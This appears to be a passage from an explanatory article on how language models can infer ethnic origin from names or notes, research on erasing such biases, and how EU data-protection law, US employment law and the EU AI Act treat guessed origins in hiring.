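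In a test by Hu and colleagues, Llama misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian because of clues in medical notes. Changing the neurons most directly involved stopped that error, but a less direct intervention left some of the bias. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing too little can give a false sense of protection, and that a sensitive trait may be hard to separate from information the task needs. For example, a model choosing a translator should ignore the applicant's origin but not the languages they speak.

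### The law on guessed origins

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, along with other "special categories" of data, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these categories broadly in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded institution to declare his interests, and an ethics commission was to publish details that included his partner's name. The Court held that the name could reveal his sexual orientation and therefore counted as sensitive data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that the protection covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including ethnic origin.

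The case didn't concern guesses about ethnicity from names. If every name that hints at an origin counted as special-category data, almost every customer list would fall under Article 9, and the judgment doesn't clearly require that. Article 9 much more clearly covers running a classifier to label people by ethnicity, because the purpose is to reveal their origin. A wrong guess may count too. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* notes that the question before the Court covered inferences that might be false. Article 9 doesn't mention nationality, but calling the output "nationality" may not avoid the rule, since a guess from a name mostly reflects ancestry.

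American employment law focuses on the employment decision rather than the guess about a person's origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. The EEOC's *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin* define this to include discrimination based on where a person or their ancestors came from, or on cultural or linguistic characteristics. The EEOC's 2014 text mentions people who lose opportunities because their name, or their spouse's, is associated with a national-origin group. EEOC guidance from 2016 covers "real or perceived" origin. On that reading, rejecting someone because a tool wrongly classified them as Iraqi could be discrimination against Iraqis.

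The EU's AI Act treats many hiring tools as high-risk and imposes extra duties on the companies that make and use them. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for many systems in Annex III, which includes hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The GDPR still applies in the meantime.

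The same amendments added Article 4a, which lets companies process special-category data to detect and correct bias. DLA Piper explains that makers of high-risk systems may do so only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. A company that wanted to guess its applicants' ethnic origins for an audit would therefore have to explain why invented applicants wouldn't be enough.
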